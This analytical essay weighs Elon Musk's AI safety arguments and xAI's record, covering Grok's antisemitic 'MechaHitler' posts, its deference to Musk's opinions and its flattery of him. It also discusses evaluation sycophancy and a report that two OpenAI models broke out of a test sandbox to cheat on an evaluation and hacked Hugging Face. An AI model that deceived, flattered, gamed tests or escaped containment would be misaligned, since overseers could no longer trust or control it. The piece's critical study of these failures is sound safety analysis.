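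Patel asked how xAI would stop a model from cheating in training, for instance by claiming to have designed a working rocket engine when it hasn't. Musk answered that "reality is the best verifier" because nobody can fool physics. Patel pointed out that an AI could understand physics perfectly and still fool the humans checking its work. Musk first replied that humans deceive each other all the time, which doesn't answer the objection. He then gave a much better answer, that developers need "debuggers" to trace a mistake or attempted deception inside the model, down to single artificial neurons if necessary, and find the stage of training that caused it. He praised Anthropic's work on this. Such tools would be valuable, but developers could use them on an AI with any set of values, so they are no reason to prefer truth-seeking.

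Patel also doubted that honesty about science would spread to everything else, since physicists had made real discoveries while working for the Nazis and the Soviets. Musk replied that they were stuck in those systems and did not necessarily believe in them, citing the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun. That may excuse some of the physicists, but the example supports Patel's doubt about AI, because von Braun had to be rigorous to build rockets that flew, and he built them for the Nazis.

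### How truthful is Grok?

Engineers can test a rocket against physics, but contested political questions often have no such test, so someone has to decide which sources to trust. Even a simple search can go wrong in this way. In 2023, Hagy cited the sociologist Francesca Tripodi's example that people who ask Google why the sky is blue get different answers from people who ask why it is white. Musk told Patel that Grok should say things that are "correct, not politically correct", reasoning from true and consistent starting points. xAI has tried to build Grok to that standard, and Grok's record is the best available test of how well it can.

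In July 2025, Grok attacked Jews and called itself "MechaHitler" in many posts on X, as Fortune (2025) reported. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, xAI had earlier instructed it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. xAI deleted posts, apologised and blamed a code update that had made Grok rely too heavily on extremist views from X users. Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated".

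These explanations are plausible, and they would clear xAI of wanting an antisemitic chatbot, but they don't help the safety plan. xAI had asked for a truth-seeking AI, and an AI that picks up the opinions of whoever is talking to it isn't seeking the truth. The episode is evidence for the critics' other claim, that asking for a value and rewarding it may produce something else. It doesn't show that a truth-seeking AI would be dangerous, because Grok wasn't one.

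Grok 4 came out the same week. On launch day, users reported that when they asked for its opinion on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, it searched X for Musk's statements and answered accordingly. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* reports that when asked for its surname and nothing else, it consistently replied "Hitler". xAI explained that the model had no opinion of its own, so it looked for what xAI or Musk thought in order to match the company, and that its searches for a surname had turned up jokes about "MechaHitler". The company changed the model's instructions. *Don't Change My View* (2025) prints a Grok 4 system prompt, the standing text that a chatbot receives before each conversation, which tells the model to "trust your own knowledge and values" even if search results are about Grok.

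If xAI's account is right, Grok inferred that it should consult Musk's views without being told to, which is arguably more worrying than if xAI had instructed it to. Its bias towards Musk appeared again in November 2025, when it told users that he was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James, among other compliments. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", meaning that users had manipulated Grok. In July he had said that xAI was fixing much the same vulnerability.

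Grok 4 was meanwhile very good at answering hard academic questions correctly. In xAI's own tests, it scored 38.6% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of PhD-level questions, against 26.9% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 24.9% for OpenAI's o3. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, also found it ahead of its main rivals in scientific reasoning. Yet the same model checked Musk's posts before giving an opinion on a war. This is the split Patel described, and it counts against the hope that truthfulness about physics will spread to everything else.

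Studies disagree about Grok's politics. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit of xAI's AI-written encyclopedia, reports that some earlier evaluations put Grok among the left-leaning majority of models, while one found it the only right-leaning model of eight. A comparison of nine models found Grok the most ideologically expressive. The results may differ because researchers tested different versions with different questions. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) also cites a study, "Political bias audits of LLMs capture sycophancy to the inferred auditor", which suggests that chatbots adjust their answers to whoever seems to be asking.

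These results make it hard to claim that xAI has removed political slant from Grok. They don't settle whether Grok is truthful, because a model's political leaning doesn't determine whether its answers are correct.

### Putting values back in

Musk's remedies have moved away from the original plan. After the July 2025 posts, he wanted to train new versions of Grok on data stripped of material that might contaminate its thinking, according to Yudkowsky and Soares, who doubt that this will fix the underlying problem. Removing falsehoods from the data would fit with truth-seeking, though someone at xAI would have to decide what is false. According to 虎嗅网's summary of the Isaacson interview, he also worries that a superintelligence may absorb stories in which AI destroys humanity, and wants the technology industry to supply more hopeful ones. That may well be good for safety, but it means choosing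 training data for its effect on a model's character, and the other laboratories could defend much of their training in the same way.

By December 2026 he was proposing explicit values. According to 虎嗅网, he told *Tablet* that people should defend freedom of action, thought and speech, along with reward by merit, and find a way to instil these values in AI. He recalled and approved of a suggestion made years earlier at an AI safety conference in Puerto Rico that an AI could aim to maximise the freedom of action of humanity as a whole, letting people do what they like as long as they don't harm others.

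This goal is a clear improvement on curiosity. It rules out most of Alexander's nightmare scenarios, because people in tanks or control groups have very little freedom of action, and it makes humans matter for a reason other than entertainment. It is also a morality, since an AI that maximised total freedom would have to decide what counts as harm and how much of one person's freedom to trade for another's. Musk says these values are not widely shared around the world, so his 2023 question about whose morality a company would be programming now applies to him. xAI would also have to instil these values with the same kind of training that has not reliably made Grok truthful.

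## Has taking part had the effect he said it would?

Musk told Joe Rogan that as a participant he could at least "try to" influence the direction of AI. He has taken part twice, through OpenAI from 2015 to 2018 and through xAI since 2023, which is long enough to judge whether he has had the influence he hoped for.

### When does joining lower the risk?

A new laboratory can lower the risk from AI if it is safer than the others and gets ahead of them. But it also adds a competitor, and if the others respond by spending less time on safety, the risk rises whenever the new laboratory doesn't take the lead. Joining the race therefore lowers the total risk only if having a safer laboratory in the lead reduces the risk more than the faster race increases it.

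The numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% if Musk stays out, which is the top of the range he has used. If he joins, his laboratory has a 15% chance of leading, which would lower the risk to 10%. In the other 85% of cases someone else leads, and the faster race raises the risk to 22%. The total risk is then 0.15 × 10% + 0.85 × 22%, or 20.2%, slightly worse than if he had stayed out. If his joining had not sped up the race, the total would have been 18.5%.

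| Case | Chance his laboratory leads | Risk if it leads | Risk if another leads | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He stays out | none | n/a | 20% | 20% |
| He joins, same pace | 15% | 10% | 20% | 18.5% |
| He joins, faster race | 15% | 10% | 22% | 20.2% |
| He joins with a weaker laboratory, faster race | 5% | 10% | 22% | 21.4% |

If Musk has a 15% chance of leading, he does more harm than good once he adds more than about 1.8 percentage points of risk by speeding up the race. If his chance is 5%, the threshold is only about half a point. Leading brings no gain if his laboratory is no safer than its rivals.

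Musk could fairly object that a participant who never leads may still change what the leaders do, for example by persuading them to test their models more carefully or by supporting a law that binds them all.

### How close is Grok to leading?

Musk has said that Grok is behind. In July 2026 he called Anthropic "obviously currently the leader in AI" (Zimmermann, 2026, *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner*). Less than a year earlier, he had written that "winning was never in the set of possible outcomes for Anthropic" (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *'I was clearly wrong'*). Misjudging a competitor this badly is a reason to distrust his estimate of his own chances too.

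He sounded more confident on 12 August, when his company released Grok 4.6. *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6* (Hall, 2026) covered the company's claim to have matched OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and *SpaceX Just Unveiled Grok 4.6* (Terzo, 2026) quoted Musk calling it "objectively #1". But about three days later, he told Cursor's staff that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind its competitors and that he wasn't used to losing, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*.

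He may have meant both statements. His public boast was about intelligence, speed and cost, while his remarks to Cursor seem to have been partly about Grok's place in the market. A boss giving a pep talk also has a reason to exaggerate how much catching up there is to do. But other evidence supports the gloomier statement. *Not ‘Used to Losing’* (Pearl, 2026) recalls that Musk wrote in March that xAI "was not built right first time around", and cites a Bloomberg report that xAI staff frequently used Anthropic's Claude for coding. *Reid Hoffman says SpaceX ‘isn’t an AI company’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) noted that all 11 of xAI's original co-founders had left by May.

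Musk blames his own inattention. In TMTPost's translation of the Isaacson interview, he says that xAI began as a side project, or even a side project of a side project, and that the election and his government work then distracted him for a year. By his count, he had been properly back at the company for little more than one of its three years. This candid explanation fits badly with the participant argument. If he started xAI because AGI was coming and only participants could influence it, one would expect him to have given it more time.

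### Is xAI a safer laboratory?

Catching up would lower the risk only if xAI were more careful than the company that would otherwise lead, and xAI has a poor safety record.

In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, xAI signed commitments that included disclosing what its models could do and being open about its risk assessments. In July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a system card, the report describing a model's testing, limits and dangers. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, notes that Google and OpenAI had also released models before their cards were ready, but that most leading laboratories had published some safety information for their most powerful models.

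Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the omission "reckless" and wondered which tests xAI had run and whether it had run them properly. Marks works for a competitor, but anyone could check whether the report existed. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. He answered the charge that xAI had done no testing, but he gave no results, so Marks's questions remained open.

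xAI published a card for Grok 4 about six weeks after the release, in August 2025, along with a finished version of its Risk Management Framework, the document that sets out when it considers a model safe enough to deploy. For the danger of losing control of a model, xAI relied on a test called MASK, which measures how often a model under pressure says something it doesn't believe. The company's condition for deployment was a dishonesty rate below one in two. That is a very loose limit for a company whose whole safety plan is to build an AI that tells the truth.

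The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter that Musk signed, grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index. It gave xAI a D in both the summer and winter of 2025, while Anthropic got a C+ both times. The summer edition concluded that every major company lacked a robust safety strategy. The grades depend heavily on what companies publish, so xAI might be doing more than outsiders can see. But Musk would then be asking the public to trust him about xAI's safety work, while other laboratories supply at least some evidence of theirs.

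There is little sign of change in 2026. In February Mowshowitz wrote of discussions about safety, "or the lack thereof", at xAI, and Pearl mentions a European investigation into sexual deepfakes that users made with Grok. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to giving independent evaluators lasting access much like an employee's, with offices, badges and company laptops. Huamani (2026) described these commitments in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, a round-up of the industry's positions, and reported that Musk supported a slowdown, but mentioned no similar commitment from him.

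On this evidence, the illustration's assumption that Musk's laboratory would halve the risk if it led was too favorable to him. xAI looks less careful than Anthropic, and if it is, overtaking Anthropic would increase the risk.

### Did he speed up the race?

Musk agreed when Isaacson pointed out the irony that OpenAI, Musk's first attempt at taking part, had led to Anthropic and that both had accelerated AI. In TMTPost's translation, he calls this a typical unintended consequence and says that reality maximises irony as well as amusement.

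The admission is more credible because it weakens his own argument. It also supports part of that argument, since helping to found OpenAI may have influenced AI more than anything a spectator has done. But the influence went in a direction he didn't want, and he couldn't correct it after he left. According to The News International, he told *The Economist* that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they had lost trust in Altman's leadership, and he described Dario Amodei as principled and really worried about AI. If he is right about Amodei, helping to start OpenAI did some good by his own standards, because it accidentally led to a safer laboratory.

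xAI has probably put less pressure on its rivals than OpenAI did, because leaders have less reason to hurry when the company behind them is struggling. Musk's bigger effect on the pace now may come from his computers. SpaceX rents computing power to Anthropic, and by November 2026 the price was $1.25 billion a month, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* (2026). Anthropic's filings with the US securities regulator put the possible total at $120.5 billion, as IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) reported.

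This deal could be the best thing Musk has done for AI safety. If Anthropic is the most careful of the leading companies, then helping it stay ahead does what he wanted xAI to do, and is more likely to succeed. He had the computers to offer because he was building AI himself, and he vetted Anthropic's team first.

But the same computers also let the leader train faster, and its rivals will want to keep up. Musk also doesn't seem keen to use his power as a supplier. He wrote in July that he "would never cut them off in a way that hurt them badly". That is decent behaviour towards a customer, but it gives up most of the leverage he might have had if Anthropic became reckless. By November he was publicly mocking Anthropic's fears and suggesting that the company might create the superintelligence it was afraid of. He may have been teasing, but if he meant it, he was renting Anthropic the computers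 that could make that possible.

### Laws and tests

Musk has also tried to influence every laboratory at once. His most creditable attempt was probably his support for SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut their models down, and made them liable for catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. In August 2024 Musk wrote on X that it was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month.

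The bill would have covered xAI as well, so Musk was backing a rule that could cost him money, though a cynic might reply that it would have cost the leading companies more. His post supporting the bill meant more coming from a developer than it would have from a famous outsider, because the bill's opponents were arguing that the industry couldn't operate under it. This is the kind of influence that, according to the participant argument, comes from taking part, even though the bill failed.

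In 2026, Musk proposed that rival laboratories test each other's models before release, starting "immediately". The scheme can work only if laboratories take part. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*, reports that competitors would get a week or two with each new model, and that the government would step in only if one of them found a problem that the developer wasn't fixing. Musk thinks officials rarely understand the most advanced AI well enough to judge it, while competitors do and have a motive to "keep each other honest".

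In September he extended the idea to China's leading developers, according to *AI's Biggest Companies Are Calling For A Slowdown* (IBTimes, 2026). *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet the following week, but that experts thought a sweeping AI agreement unlikely.

Competitors have an incentive to find each other's faults, but also to invent them, because delaying one company helps the others. Two weeks with an unreleased model would also give them a good chance to learn how to copy it. Or they might go easy on each other, hoping for the same treatment. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, objected to leaving safety coordination to the leading laboratories, saying that "a handful of entities" must not control it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that each company has the responsibility and the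 incentive to make its own models safe, without a coordinated slowdown. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia thinks market forces are enough.

The timing of the tests is a more practical problem. In July, two OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment to cheat on an internal evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a start-up that runs a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was still testing the models, so a review by rivals shortly before release would have come too late to prevent the hack, while evaluators working inside the company might have had a chance.

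The industry has so far preferred other arrangements. Six large companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, share information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, but they don't show each other unreleased models, and xAI wasn't a member in July. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a standards body that the industry would probably fund. OpenAI gave the US government an early look at the plans and capabilities of GPT-5.6 Sol, which involved officials early in the process, the stage at which Musk least wanted them.

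Musk's feud with Altman is another obstacle. He told *The Economist* in July that "if we have to talk, we'll talk". In the Isaacson interview, broadcast in October, he said he was thinking of raising the plan with Anthropic, but that he and Altman were on such bad terms that they couldn't talk, according to TMTPost. Mutual testing without OpenAI would miss one of the companies that most needs testing. Musk could still start by giving Anthropic an unreleased version of Grok to test, which wouldn't require Altman's agreement.

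### Is it about money, or beating Altman?

OpenAI says Musk's real motive is rivalry. In February 2025 he led a group of investors that offered $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI, and in April OpenAI countersued, accusing him of trying to slow a competitor for his own benefit. He had already started xAI by then, so he stood to gain commercially from weakening OpenAI, whatever he felt about its mission.

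At the trial in spring 2026, OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, questioned Musk's commitment to safety. According to the live coverage in *Musk’s broader AI safety commitment (or lack thereof) comes up* (2026), Savitt asked whether he had ever posted on Twitter or X about AI regulation, and Musk didn't know off the top of his head. Savitt also sounded doubtful that Musk had spoken to Barack Obama about AI safety, and asked whether any press report or White House statement mentioned it. The exchange made Musk look careless about a subject he calls vital, but it isn't good evidence that he never cared, because he had posted his support for SB 1047 less than two years before.

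The verdict doesn't settle his motives either, because the case was decided on timing. Musk had sought $150 billion from OpenAI, Altman, Microsoft and others. In May the jury found that he had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the case on that ground, as The News International reported. KQED's *What Did We Learn from the Elon Musk-Sam Altman Trial?* (2026) rightly called the result a legal victory for Altman. Musk said he would appeal.

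Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, criticizes Musk's AI business. In June 2026 he called xAI "a complete train wreck" and described SpaceX's acquisition of AI companies such as Cursor as an attempt to "buy your way into relevance". He compared its computing business to a "premium-priced CoreWeave", referring to a company that rents out AI hardware. Lichtenberg notes that Hoffman has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, which gives him a financial stake in xAI's competitors.

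Hoffman's comparison suggests a subtler conflict of interest than greed, because a company that rents out AI hardware benefits when its customers are in a hurry. SpaceX also made AI central to its pitch when it sold shares to the public on 12 June, so Musk now answers to investors who expect growth. Sutskever and Brockman had warned him about the same pressure at Tesla in 2017.

In the Isaacson interview, Musk replies that his wealth is mostly shares in SpaceX and Tesla, that one person can consume only so much, and that most of his fortune will go to a foundation for settling other planets and spreading sustainable energy. He says he needs enough votes in his companies to protect long, risky projects, including AI, from short-term investors. He adds that the rich won't control AI in the end, because it will control itself.

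This is a reasonable answer to the charge that he wants money to spend, but a weaker one to the charge that he wants control, since he says openly that he wants enough control to keep others from interfering. It also doesn't explain why he needs to catch up with Anthropic, whose staff he had vetted and whose leader he had praised. A simpler explanation is that he wasn't used to losing, as he reportedly told Cursor's staff.

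Musk could make AI safer or more dangerous whether he is sincere or hates losing. His motives matter mainly because they help predict what he will do when safety and speed conflict. When xAI had to choose in July 2025, it released Grok 4 six weeks before publishing the safety report.
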